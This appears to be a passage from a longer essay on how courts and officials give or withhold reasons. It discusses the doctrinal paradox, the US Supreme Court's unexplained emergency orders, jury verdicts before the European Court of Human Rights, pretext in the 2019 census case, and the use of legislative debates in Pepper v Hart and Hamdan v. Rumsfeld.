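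The US Supreme Court publishes its votes, so readers can sometimes see that it reached an outcome even though a majority rejected each ground for it. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia bring certain cases in federal court. Three of the five relied on Congress's special powers over the District, and the other two argued that the District counts as a "State" under the Constitution. Six justices rejected the first ground and seven rejected the second, but the law survived because the justices voted on the outcome rather than on each ground.

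In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the votes on the separate issues decided the case instead. Oreste Fulminante had told a fellow prisoner, a paid FBI informant, that he had killed his eleven-year-old stepdaughter. The informant had offered to protect him from other inmates in return for the truth. Arizona used the confession to convict Fulminante of murder, and the trial court sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether using a coerced confession can ever be a harmless error (a mistake that did not affect the verdict), and, if so, whether it was harmless in this trial.

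| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result on their own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | Gave no view | Conviction stands |

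Five justices would have upheld the conviction if each had followed only his or her own views. But majorities had found that the confession was coerced and that using it was not harmless, which together required a new trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy believed that Fulminante had confessed voluntarily, but he accepted the majority's contrary finding in this case to give the Arizona courts a clear mandate in a capital case. His vote made a majority of five for a new trial.

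No rule required Kennedy to do this, and if he had voted only on the outcome, the conviction would have stood. He explained his choice in a separate opinion, so anyone can draw up the table. In the Luxembourg style, the court would have issued a single judgment finding that the confession was coerced and ordering a new trial, and readers would have assumed that the judges who voted for the order agreed with both conclusions.

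### Emergency orders without reasons

The EU court publishes its reasons but not its disagreements, while the Supreme Court's emergency orders often include several pages of dissent but no explanation of the majority's decision. Parties seek these orders to suspend a lower court's ruling or a government policy while litigation continues. The justices usually decide on short written arguments, without a hearing. Critics call these cases the "shadow docket", while some justices prefer "interim docket".

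The Court decides fifty to eighty cases a year after full briefing and argument, and disposes of thousands of other matters by order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026). Most of those orders are routine. ProPublica's *Most Supreme Court rulings are secretive votes with little justification* (2026) counted 63 shadow-docket orders in the term that ended in October 2025, excluding procedural requests and stays of execution, compared with 56 decisions on the ordinary docket. Shadow-docket orders had not outnumbered ordinary decisions in any earlier term in the two decades of records it examined. The 63 include orders that came with an explanation, so the figure does not measure how often the Court gave no reasons.

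The best evidence on how often the US Supreme Court gives no reasons comes from the Trump administration's emergency applications. By March 2026 the Court had considered more than 30 of these and sided with the administration in 80 per cent, according to the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026). In 2025 it gave at least some rationale in 14 of 21 orders that favoured the administration and none in the other seven, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court expands its 'emergency' docket*. The law professor Stephen Vladeck counted seven unexplained grants within ten weeks that summer, and about as many with a little explanation, according to Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why*. Orders without any reasons were therefore less common than some criticism implies, although "some rationale" can mean a single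 paragraph.

An unexplained order can leave a judge to guess what it covers. Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, had issued an injunction requiring the government to give migrants notice and a chance to object before deporting them to countries where they had no ties. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction without explanation on 23 June 2025. NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge* uses the suspension as an example of how unexplained orders create uncertainty. Eight men were then in US custody in Djibouti under a second order, which Murphy had issued after finding that the government had violated the first. With no majority reasoning to go on, he relied on Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, in which she wrote that the second order was not before the Court, and ruled that it still applied. Ten days later the Supreme Court ruled that it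 did not. Justice Elena Kagan, who had dissented in June, agreed with the majority this time because a judge cannot enforce an injunction that the Supreme Court has suspended.

In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Court said that its emergency orders do not settle the legal merits but should inform how judges use their discretion in similar cases. It then let the president remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission because it had let him remove members of two labour agencies in May. The May order included a short explanation that lower courts could compare with the facts before them. When an order gives no reasons, a judge must guess whether the justices doubted the merits of the claim, the plaintiffs' right to sue or the breadth of the injunction, each of which has very different consequences for the next case.

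Some judges had not known that emergency orders carried the force of precedent, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court expands 'emergency' docket — and Trump's power* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that ten of the twelve judges NBC News interviewed called the lack of explanation a problem. In *Sniping by justices underscores tension over Supreme Court's 'shadow docket'*, Fritze (2026) reported that lower courts were still debating in April 2026 how far the orders bound them, and that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a lecture at Yale, had dismissed the orders as "scratch paper musings" that did real harm.

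Defenders of the practice point out that the justices do not choose which emergencies reach them and have to rule on each one. The Supreme Court advocate Kannon Shanmugam said at a Federalist Society event that it takes time for several justices to agree on reasoning, according to NewsNation. An order without reasons can go out sooner. The doctrinal paradox suggests that in some cases more time would not help, because five justices may agree only on the order. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended the practice at a conference of judges in summer 2025 by warning of a "lock-in effect", in which a hurried written opinion commits the Court to a view that it might abandon after full argument.

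Kavanaugh shares the worry that Schauer attributes to cautious courts, and it is a good reason to say little in a case whose facts are still developing. But it conflicts with the instruction in *Boyle*. If the justices are too unsure of their reasons to write them down, lower courts have little basis for extending the result to other cases. The Court could have avoided the conflict by limiting the effect of unexplained orders to the parties, or by stating in a sentence which of the government's arguments it accepted.

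Courts sometimes explain their orders much later. In September 2025 Chief Justice John Roberts suspended a ruling that had reinstated Rebecca Slaughter, a federal trade commissioner whom Trump had dismissed. Straight Arrow News' *The Supreme Court's use of emergency orders is on the rise* noted that the Court heard her case that December while she remained out of her job. By the end of its term in June 2026 the Court had overruled the 1935 precedent that protected officials like her. The final decision matched the interim one, but the order had been in full effect for most of a year without a full opinion that anyone could criticize.

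On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by five to four that Trump could not remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Roberts gave the majority's reasons in a written opinion, but three of the four dissenters objected that the majority had settled such an important matter through the emergency procedure, before the lower courts had finished with it. Roberts replied that this was a matter of "prudence" on which people could disagree, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court supercharges its 'shadow docket,' dividing the justices* (2026). Taraleigh Davis, who studies the emergency docket, took his reply as an honest admission that the Court has no rule about when to use it. In August, Wegman's *Dragging the Supreme Court Out of the Shadows* (2026) called on Congress to end unexplained rulings.

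### What can stand in for a jury's reasons

Juries usually publish neither reasons nor dissents, and they can send people to prison for life. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether that is fair in *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). Richard Taxquet, a former political aide, received a 20-year sentence in 2004 for his part in the assassination of the Belgian politician André Cools, according to the Law Gazette. The jury tried him with seven other defendants. It answered yes, without explanation, to four questions about whether he was guilty of murder and attempted murder and whether he had planned them.

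A smaller chamber of the Strasbourg court first ruled in his favour in terms that threatened juries across Europe. The chamber wanted the verdict to indicate "the precise reasons" for each answer, according to The Irish Times' *Court ruling could lead to end of jury trial system*. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* reported that the judge in a Dublin murder trial announced that he would ask the jury for its reasons, and dropped the plan only when both prosecution and defence objected.

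The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of 17 judges that can rehear such cases, also ruled for Taxquet but on narrower grounds. It held that jurors need not give reasons if the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the proceedings. The judge's directions can tell jurors which legal tests to apply and what evidence bears on them. Precise questions can show which facts the jurors must have accepted, and an appeal can correct a verdict that the evidence does not support. The Grand Chamber found that Taxquet did not have enough of these safeguards. The questions to the jury were neither precise nor specific to him, so the answers did not tell him which evidence had persuaded the jurors. Belgian law also gave him no appeal on the facts.

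Under these safeguards, lawyers and judges write the indictment, the directions and the questions before the jurors vote. The resulting record cannot be a rationalization of the verdict, but it also cannot show why the jurors reached it. An appeal court working from this record therefore checks whether the judge explained the law correctly and whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, rather than how the jury actually reasoned.

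In Taxquet v. Belgium, one concurring judge at the European Court of Human Rights thought that a duty to give reasons would undermine the jury system. He also noted that Belgium had already changed its law after the first ruling in the case. Its assize courts, which try the most serious crimes with a jury, must now state the main reasons for a conviction, and the professional judges help the jurors formulate them. Taxquet's challenge therefore led to fuller reasons for later defendants than the Grand Chamber required.

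The limits of the safeguards became clearer in *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), about a trial held before the reform. Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children, and the only real dispute was whether she was responsible for her actions. The psychiatrists told the jury that a severe mental disorder had left her unable to control herself. The jury convicted her without explaining why it disagreed. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found the trial fair, partly because the later sentencing judgment mentioned how resolutely and coldly she had acted. The dissenting judges replied that the lack of reasons on her guilt and responsibility did not meet the standard set in *Taxquet*. The sentencing judgment gave reasons for her life term but not for the jurors' rejection of the psychiatrists' conclusion.

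## When the stated reason was not the real one: the 2020 census case

Unlike the Belgian jurors, who did not have to explain why they rejected the psychiatrists' conclusion, an American government agency usually has to explain an important decision, and a court can set the decision aside if the explanation is inadequate. In 2019 the US Supreme Court thought the published reasons for a decision about the census could support it, but sent the decision back because the evidence suggested that the government had acted for other reasons.

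### What courts ask of an agency's reasons

An agency cannot defend a decision in court with reasons it thought of later. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). A utility company needed approval for its reorganization plan from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. While the plan was pending, the company's managers bought some of its preferred stock. The SEC let the other holders of this stock exchange it for shares in the new company but made the managers surrender theirs at cost, because it thought earlier court rulings on managers' duties required this. The Court found that the rulings did not require it. The SEC might have had good grounds of its own for the order, but it had not stated them, and the Court judged the order only on the grounds in the record. By the same rule, an appeal body could not uphold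 the committee's decision to refuse the bakery because of the smell if the committee's notice mentioned only the vans.

Courts are less strict with Congress and with one another. As Stack notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, they regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never gave, and an appeals court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons.

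The stated reasons must also make sense. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a road safety agency's explanation for dropping a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency expected manufacturers to install automatic belts that people could detach, and doubted that these would save many lives. But it had ignored the fact that a driver must remember to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. It also had not explained why it did not require belts that nobody could detach. The Court said an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (quoted in Pierce, 2026, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*).

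Courts applying *Chenery* and *State Farm* do not ask what actually motivated an official. They avoid that question out of respect for another branch of government, and they normally read only the administrative record, the file of materials that the official considered. As an exception, *Overton Park* (1971) allows challengers who make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" to question officials about their thinking.

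Lawyers distinguish post hoc rationalizations from pretexts. A post hoc rationalization is a reason that an agency adds after a decision to defend it, and *Chenery* excludes it. A pretext is a reason that an agency gives when it makes the decision, to conceal the one it is acting on. *Chenery* does not exclude a pretext, because the agency gave it at the time.

### How the Commerce Department found its reason

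Every ten years the US census counts all residents, citizens or not. The count determines how many seats in the House of Representatives and how much federal money each state gets. Until 1950 the census asked every household about citizenship, and after that it asked only a sample. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, opposed asking everyone again because it expected many noncitizens not to respond.

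In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone whether they were a US citizen. He said in a memo that the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids states to draw electoral districts that dilute minority votes. Courts need to know how many voting-age citizens live in a district to decide whether a minority could form a majority there. The existing figures came from a yearly survey of about 2.6 per cent of households and were not available for individual census blocks. The Census Bureau recommended taking the information from other agencies' records instead. Ross replied that those records were missing for more than a tenth of the population, and chose to combine them with a question on the census form.

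The memo described a department responding to a request. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case in New York, found a different sequence of events, and his findings are reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2019). Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office in early 2017. His director of policy, Earl Comstock, did not know why Ross wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Comstock approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, and both turned him down. In July Kris Kobach, then the Kansas secretary of state, emailed Ross urging him to add the question. Kobach complained that noncitizens were counted when seats in Congress were allocated, and he did not mention voting rights.

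By September Comstock had still found no agency willing to request the citizenship question, so Ross contacted Attorney General Jeff Sessions. An aide to Sessions told Ross's office that "we can do whatever you all need us to do". John Gore, the acting head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, then drafted the request using a memo and a handwritten note from James Uthmeier, a Commerce Department lawyer. Gore also consulted Mark Neuman, an adviser to Ross who seems to have been the first to suggest citing the Voting Rights Act. Arthur Gary, a career official who had not written the letter, signed it and sent it to the Bureau on 12 December 2017.

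Ten days later the Bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, offered to produce the block-level figures from existing records, which he said would be more accurate and cost less. He proposed that technical experts from both sides meet, as they normally do when an agency asks for new data. Sessions decided not to pursue the offer, and in February Jarmin told his colleagues, "They do not want to meet."

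The Voting Rights Act reason was timely under *Chenery*, because Gary's letter arrived three months before Ross's memo. But Ross had made up his mind before the letter arrived, and the department had published nothing that showed when he decided.

### How the file came out

Eighteen states, several cities and a group of immigrant organizations sued. In June 2018 the government gave the court an administrative record that in effect began with Gary's letter. Soon afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a short second memo acknowledging that he had begun considering the question shortly after his appointment, and that his staff had asked whether the Justice Department "would support, and if so would request" it.

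The second memo showed that the file was incomplete. Furman ordered the government to complete it, and the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages, including the emails about Comstock's search. He also let the plaintiffs question officials under oath. Gore agreed in his testimony that the Justice Department did not need citizenship data from the census to enforce the Voting Rights Act, and said he did not know whether such data would be more precise than the data the department already had. The Supreme Court stopped the plaintiffs from questioning Ross himself.

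After an eight-day trial, Furman ruled in January 2019 that the Voting Rights Act reason was a pretext and that Ross's decision was unreasonable and violated the census statute. He could not find that Ross had meant to discriminate against immigrants, and noted that Ross's own testimony would have been the best evidence of his intent. Two other district courts also found that the stated reason was a pretext, according to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*.

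### A reasonable choice, sent back

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), and different majorities joined different parts of it. He first held that the Constitution and the census statute allowed Ross to ask about citizenship, and that the evidence could support Ross's choice. If the Bureau relied on records alone, it would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding the question would cut this to 13.8 million, though some people would give wrong answers. The Bureau preferred to use records alone but could not measure which method's errors would be worse. It predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent, but it could not rule out other explanations for the pattern behind that estimate, such as the length of the earlier forms. Roberts concluded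 that the choice was "reasonable and reasonably explained" and that Furman should not have substituted his own judgment for Ross's.

Under *State Farm* alone, Ross would have won. But Roberts also compared the explanation with the expanded file. He saw nothing improper in a new secretary arriving with a policy in mind, sounding out other agencies and asking lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He also accepted that officials often have unstated political reasons, which do not invalidate the stated ones. Ross, however, had given only one reason, and it "seems to have been contrived". Roberts wrote that agencies must give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that accepting invented ones would defeat the purpose. He sent the matter back to the department without holding the decision itself invalid.

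| Justices | Could the evidence support the choice? | Should the court send it back as pretextual? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Yes | Yes |
| Thomas, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Yes | No |
| Alito | Yes, if courts may review it at all | No |
| Breyer, Ginsburg, Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |

Only Roberts gave both answers. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and the other three justices in the bottom row, agreed about the pretext but thought the choice would have been unlawful even if Ross had been sincere. He relied on the Bureau's estimate that 630,000 more households would not respond, and said he knew of no voting rights case that had suffered for lack of more precise citizenship data. As in *Fulminante*, different majorities supplied the separate conclusions, but here a simple vote on the outcome would have given the same result. Five justices agreed that a pretext was enough to send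 the decision back.

Roberts found that the stated reason did not explain Ross's decision, but he did not say what the actual reason was. Some critics thought the Court should have looked harder at Ross's motive. The Intercept (2019) welcomed the result but complained that the justices had barely considered what it called the racist underpinnings of the question.

### The objection from mixed motives

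Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. If pretext mattered at all, he argued, challengers would have to show that the stated reason played no part in the decision. In his view, the file showed only that Ross had wanted the question early and for several purposes. Comstock's approach to immigration officials suggested that citizenship data had more than one use. Five other Justice Department lawyers, including the head of its voting section, had reviewed Gore's letter. Officials might have refused to meet the Bureau because they expected its staff to talk them out of the request. Courts normally presume that officials act properly, and Thomas thought this presumption should settle any remaining doubt.

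Thomas also warned that the ruling would invite opponents of almost any policy to sue over its motives. He gave the example of the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 decision to regulate broadband providers more strictly. A dissenting commissioner said that the agency had changed its position because President Obama told it to, and Republican Senate staff later described contacts with the White House and worries among career staff. Thomas thought that a judge could have found pretext there on similar evidence, and that even a failed lawsuit could tie up officials with depositions and document demands. Justice Samuel Alito added that about 1,000 federal trial judges could now order the questioning of cabinet members.

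Alito would have held that courts could not review Ross's decision at all. The census statute tells the secretary to take the census "in such form and content as he may determine", and no court had reviewed the choice of census questions in two centuries. He pointed out that Ross still answered to Congress and to the president, who answers to the voters.

The record of the case weakens Alito's alternative. When a House committee questioned Ross in March 2018, he said that the Justice Department had initiated the request. In June 2019 the House oversight committee voted to hold him and the new attorney general, William Barr, in contempt for withholding documents about the question. But it was Furman's order that added Comstock's emails to the official file.

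Thomas was right that nothing proved Ross disbelieved the Voting Rights Act argument. The government had also made this part of its case, and its question to the Court, as the Federalist Society reproduces it, assumed there was no evidence Ross "disbelieved the objective reasons in the administrative record". But an official can sincerely believe a reason without acting because of it. Ross wanted the citizenship question before anyone mentioned voting rights, and when other agencies declined to request it, Comstock had staff look into adding it without a request. This is good evidence that Ross would have gone ahead for another reason if he could have found one fit to publish.

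Thomas's worry about endless litigation is harder to answer. Roberts never said how small a part the stated reason must play before a court may call it contrived. In one passage he wrote that the Voting Rights Act had played "an insignificant role", which suggests that a reason can play some part and still be contrived. He also conceded that Furman had ordered the questioning of officials too early, but held that the 12,000 pages largely justified it afterwards. A judge in a later case could be tempted to order questioning too early as well, in the hope that the documents will justify it.

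### Does a remand only teach agencies to write better pretexts?

The managers in *Chenery* won in 1943, but the SEC reaffirmed its order on rehearing without hearing new evidence, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946). This time the SEC relied on its own judgment about the dangers of letting managers trade during a reorganization, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the Court was approving an order identical to the one it had struck down.

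An agency could respond to a finding of pretext in the same way, by making the same decision again with a better record. Ross's staff were thinking about the record early on. In August 2017 Comstock predicted that the issue would reach the Supreme Court and wrote that "we need to be diligent in preparing the administrative record". A more careful official would have made his inquiries by telephone, which would have left no emails to disclose. Even with the emails in existence, the plaintiffs might never have obtained them if Ross had not filed his second memo.

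On the day of the ruling, SCOTUSblog reported that the administration could still try again to add the question, although it had told the justices that it needed to finalize the form by the end of June. The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case* quoted California governor Gavin Newsom predicting that the administration would try again. On 2 July the government said it was printing the forms without the question. President Trump contradicted this the next day, and Justice Department lawyers began looking for a new justification. On 11 July Trump gave up on adding the question and ordered other agencies to share their citizenship records with the Commerce Department, which was close to what the Bureau had originally recommended. The Congressional Research Service (2019) judged that the remaining lawsuits over the question were probably moot.

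Barr blamed the printing schedule rather than the law, and with another year the department might have produced a reason that survived in court. But finding a presentable reason had used up much of the time. Comstock and Ross spent most of 2017 looking for an agency to make the request, and that November Ross wrote, "We are out of time." Judges who had read the emails would also have reviewed any new reason the lawyers devised in July 2019.

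A year later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, the Court made it harder to repair a decision by adding reasons afterwards. About 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children without legal status had obtained temporary protection from deportation through a programme called DACA (Wolfman, 2021). In 2017 the acting homeland security secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, saying it was unlawful. A trial judge found her explanation too thin and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left Duke's decision in place and wrote a memo defending it, largely with new policy arguments.

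In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the new arguments. Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision and give her own. The Court held that she had done neither and treated most of her memo as post hoc rationalization. Setting that material aside, it found that Duke had failed to consider whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the programme. Kavanaugh objected that the rule against late reasons should stop an agency's lawyers from inventing arguments, not the head of the agency from explaining its policy. Roberts replied that if agencies could keep adding reasons, challengers would have to keep responding to new ones. Eidelson, who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers,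 defends this part of the ruling in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020).

*(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance* (Fishman, 2023) quotes Roberts's observation that nobody disputed the department's power to end DACA. *Regents* required whoever used that power to take responsibility for a new decision. The Biden administration issued a new decision of this kind in October 2021, after a judge had set aside its first attempt to end a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico. An appeals court dismissed the longer explanation as another rationalization. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency making a new decision may reach the same result for different reasons, and it found no mismatch between stated and real reasons like the one in the census case. The ruling makes the endless lawsuits Thomas feared less likely, but it also confirms that an agency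 with enough time can repair its explanation and keep its policy.

The usual reply to the objection is that even an insincere reason constrains whoever publishes it. Ross said he wanted accurate citizenship data for voting rights cases, so the Bureau could propose a better way to get it. The refusal to discuss that proposal then became evidence against him. But his stated purpose constrained him much less when the Court reviewed the choice itself, because five justices let him reject the Bureau's advice.

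Roberts stressed that the Voting Rights Act was the only reason Ross had given. A better-advised secretary would list several reasons and might include the true one to be safe, which would at least let opponents attack it. Suppose that Ross, like Kobach, wanted to leave noncitizens out of the count used to divide seats in Congress. If he had said so, the states could have challenged that purpose directly, because the Fourteenth Amendment bases the division on "the whole number of persons in each State". No court has found that this was Ross's reason. But Uthmeier was advising colleagues on how to handle the subject in August 2017, and drafts of his legal memo, which the House oversight committee published in 2022, discussed it at length. If that was Ross's reason, citing the Voting Rights Act kept the constitutional argument out of the case.

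## Legislative debates as evidence of what a law means: Pepper v Hart and Hamdan v. Rumsfeld

Chief Justice Roberts could compare Wilbur Ross's memo with emails from Ross's staff because one official had made the census decision. Hundreds of legislators decide on a statute, and most of them publish no reasons for their votes. The closest substitute is the report of their debates, called Hansard in Britain and the Congressional Record in the United States. Lawyers use these reports to argue about what an unclear law means. In Pepper v Hart (1992), English schoolteachers used Hansard to win a tax case. In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), two American senators cited a debate that had never taken place.

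### The minister's answer about teachers' children

Malvern College, a private school in England, let its staff educate their sons there for a fifth of the normal fee. Employees had to pay income tax on such benefits, and the Finance Act 1976 set the taxable value of a benefit at "the amount of any expense incurred in or in connection with its provision", minus whatever the employee paid. The school had room for 625 boys and was not full. Nine masters and the bursar argued that their sons cost it only some extra food, laundry and stationery, which their payments covered. The Inland Revenue argued that each boy's cost was an equal share of the total cost of running the school. If that share was £5,000, the extras came to £800 and a father paid £1,000, he would owe no tax under the first reading and be taxed on £4,000 under the second.

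According to the speeches in *Pepper (Inspector of Taxes) v Hart* (1992), all but one of the judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, favoured the Revenue after a first hearing. That changed when they learned what had happened in Parliament in 1976. The government's bill would have taxed services at the price the public paid for them, but Robert Sheldon, a Treasury minister, withdrew that clause in committee. Members asked him how this would affect airline staff, hotel workers and merchant seamen, and one asked about teachers' children at fee-paying schools. Sheldon replied that the tax would depend on the cost to the employer, which would be "very small indeed in this case". An equal share of a school's costs is never very small, so he must have meant the extra cost of taking the child.

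A rule that probably dates from 1769 barred the judges from using his answer. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the main speech, listed four reasons for the rule. Parliament legislates in written words, and interpreting them is the job of the courts rather than of speakers in a debate. Searching the debates is expensive. Citizens should be able to find the law in a known text. And debates seldom deal with the question that later comes to court.

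But judges were already breaking the rule in private. Lord Griffiths admitted he had looked at Hansard many times. Lord Denning had once relied on his own reading of it, and a lawyer in the case later protested that he would have cited other passages if he had known. Open use of Hansard would at least let both sides argue about it.

After a second hearing, six of the seven judges agreed that courts could consult Hansard on three conditions. The legislation must be ambiguous or obscure, or lead to an absurdity. The material must be a statement by a minister or another promoter of the bill, along with anything needed to understand it. The statement must also be clear. Lord Mackay disagreed. He argued that lawyers could find an arguable ambiguity in almost any statute and would feel obliged to search the debates every time. But he thought the teachers should win on the words of the Act alone,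 so all seven judges ruled for them.

The teachers used the record to hold the government to its word. Sheldon, a Treasury minister, had told Parliament that a tax would be very small, but the tax authority later demanded a large one. Schauer thinks a published reason creates this kind of commitment. On this view, it matters less whether Sheldon's answer was the actual reason for anyone's vote. Only a committee heard him, although the government had already issued a press release about withdrawing the clause.

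### How courts narrowed the rule

Lord Steyn, another Law Lord, argued in a lecture in 2000 that courts should use ministers' statements only to stop a government going back on an assurance it had given Parliament. His colleagues did not go that far, but they became stricter about the three conditions. Stefan Vogenauer, in *A retreat from Pepper v Hart* (2005), traced this stricter approach to Steyn's lecture and called for courts to reverse it.

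In *Spath Holme*, also in 2000, a landlord argued that ministers could use a power to cap rents only to fight inflation. The majority did not think a provision was ambiguous just because it gave a power in open-ended terms, according to Estates Gazette's *Rent Acts (Maximum Fair Rent) Order 1999*. In the Court of Appeal's *Hyman v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2022), a couple who had bought a house with 3.5 acres hoped to save £34,950 in tax by citing a minister's statement about an earlier law with similar wording. Lord Justice Lewison refused to consider the statement because the minister had been answering a different question. Lewison also did not think the *Pepper v Hart* conditions could be used to create an ambiguity in a clear provision.

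The UK Supreme Court rejected another argument for using Hansard in *Darwall and another (Appellants) v Dartmoor National Park Authority (Respondent)* (2025). Landowners who opposed wild camping on Dartmoor said they were citing Hansard only to show the purpose of a 1985 Act, not its meaning. The court doubted that there was a real difference, and in any case found that the Act clearly allowed camping.

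Judges may now apply the same test to other documents. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026), six protesters had blocked a private road to a dairy. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing a "right" that the public at large could enjoy. The Law Commission, an official body that proposes reforms, had recommended the offence and said "rights" should be read broadly. Lord Sales, writing only for himself, applied the *Pepper* conditions to the Commission's report and found the passage too imprecise to settle the meaning. The court ordered the protesters' acquittal.

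The teachers' case is therefore hard to repeat. It depended on a member of Parliament having asked, years before the dispute, almost exactly the question the judges had to answer.

### A debate that nobody heard

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver, was held at the US base at Guantanamo Bay. His challenge to the military commission due to try him had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act in December 2005. The Act barred courts from hearing habeas corpus petitions, in which prisoners challenge their detention, from people held at Guantanamo, but it did not say plainly whether the ban covered petitions already filed. An earlier draft had applied to any case "pending on or after" the date of enactment, but the revised one dropped these words and said only when it would take effect, according to Media Matters' *NY Times profile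 of Sen. Graham ignored efforts to strip detainees* (2006).

The three main sponsors of the revised wording disagreed about what it meant. Carl Levin, a Democrat, said that it did not affect pending cases. Lindsey Graham and Jon Kyl, both Republicans, told the Supreme Court in a brief that it ended Hamdan's case. As evidence they cited an "extensive colloquy" between the two of them, printed in the Congressional Record for the day the Act passed. The Justice Department relied on the same exchange.

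Graham and Kyl submitted the whole exchange in writing, but it reads like live debate. At one point Kyl remarks that their time is almost up, and at another Senator Sam Brownback breaks in with a question.

Members of Congress routinely get their colleagues' consent to "revise and extend" their remarks, which lets them tidy up a speech, lengthen it or submit one they never gave. The Senate is supposed to mark undelivered statements with a bullet, but according to Slate, a senator can sign a statement, write "live" on it and have it printed like any other speech. Graham and Kyl argued in their brief that the Record "is presumed to reflect live debate" unless a statement carries a mark, and theirs had none.

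Hamdan's lawyers checked the claim against the television recording of the debate and found neither senator in it. Greenwald (2006), in *The fictitious Kyl/Graham "floor debate"*, says Lyle Denniston of SCOTUSblog was apparently the first to report this. When Slate's reporter asked Brownback's office whether he had spoken live, an aide said yes. The reporter mentioned the recording, and the aide promised to call back but never did. Senate officials confirmed that the exchange had been inserted. Accounts differ on whether it was inserted just before the final vote or after it, but either way the senators voting had not heard it.

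In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled by five to three in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that it could hear the case and that the military commission was unlawful. Justice John Paul Stevens relied mainly on the text and its drafting. Congress had expressly applied two other parts of the same section to pending cases but not the ban on habeas petitions, and it had rejected a version that would have applied the ban to them too. He added that senators' statements before the vote supported this reading. In a footnote he gave no weight to the Graham and Kyl exchange because it seemed to have been inserted after the debate, noting that Kyl had introduced his remarks as being about the "now-completed" bill.

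A later speech in the Congressional Record accused Hamdan's lawyers of misleading the Court about the nature of the Senate statements. It also claimed that the majority had found Congress's intention "most expressly" in those statements, which exaggerates their role. Stevens presented them as further support for a conclusion he had already drawn from the text.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the insertion made no difference because senators usually speak to an almost empty chamber. He argued that a statement gave the views of one senator whether it was "spoken where no Senator hears, or written where no Senator reads". He also accused the majority of being selective, since some remarks that senators had clearly made before the vote suggested that the Act did cover pending cases.

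That September, Congress passed a new law that applied the ban to all pending cases "without exception", wording that was clear without a colloquy to explain it. The Court held in 2008 that this ban was unconstitutional.

### One senator and a chamber of a hundred

Stevens and Scalia were partly answering different questions. Stevens asked whether the Congressional Record was accurate. Outsiders can check that against a recording, and Congress could largely fix inaccuracies by marking every undelivered speech. Scalia's objection would apply even if Graham and Kyl had read every word aloud on the Senate floor.

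As a textualist, he held that a law means what its words would convey to a reasonable reader, whatever the legislators hoped to achieve. Speeches made in debate are not part of the text that both chambers pass and the president signs. Legislators can also support the same words for different reasons, and a majority may share no reason, a problem related to the doctrinal paradox in courts. The Senate approved the revised amendment about detainees by 84 votes to 14 in November 2005. Graham and Levin both voted for it, but a Republican staff member told Slate that the sponsors had "agreed to disagree" about its meaning, so no statement by either man could have shown what the 84 intended.

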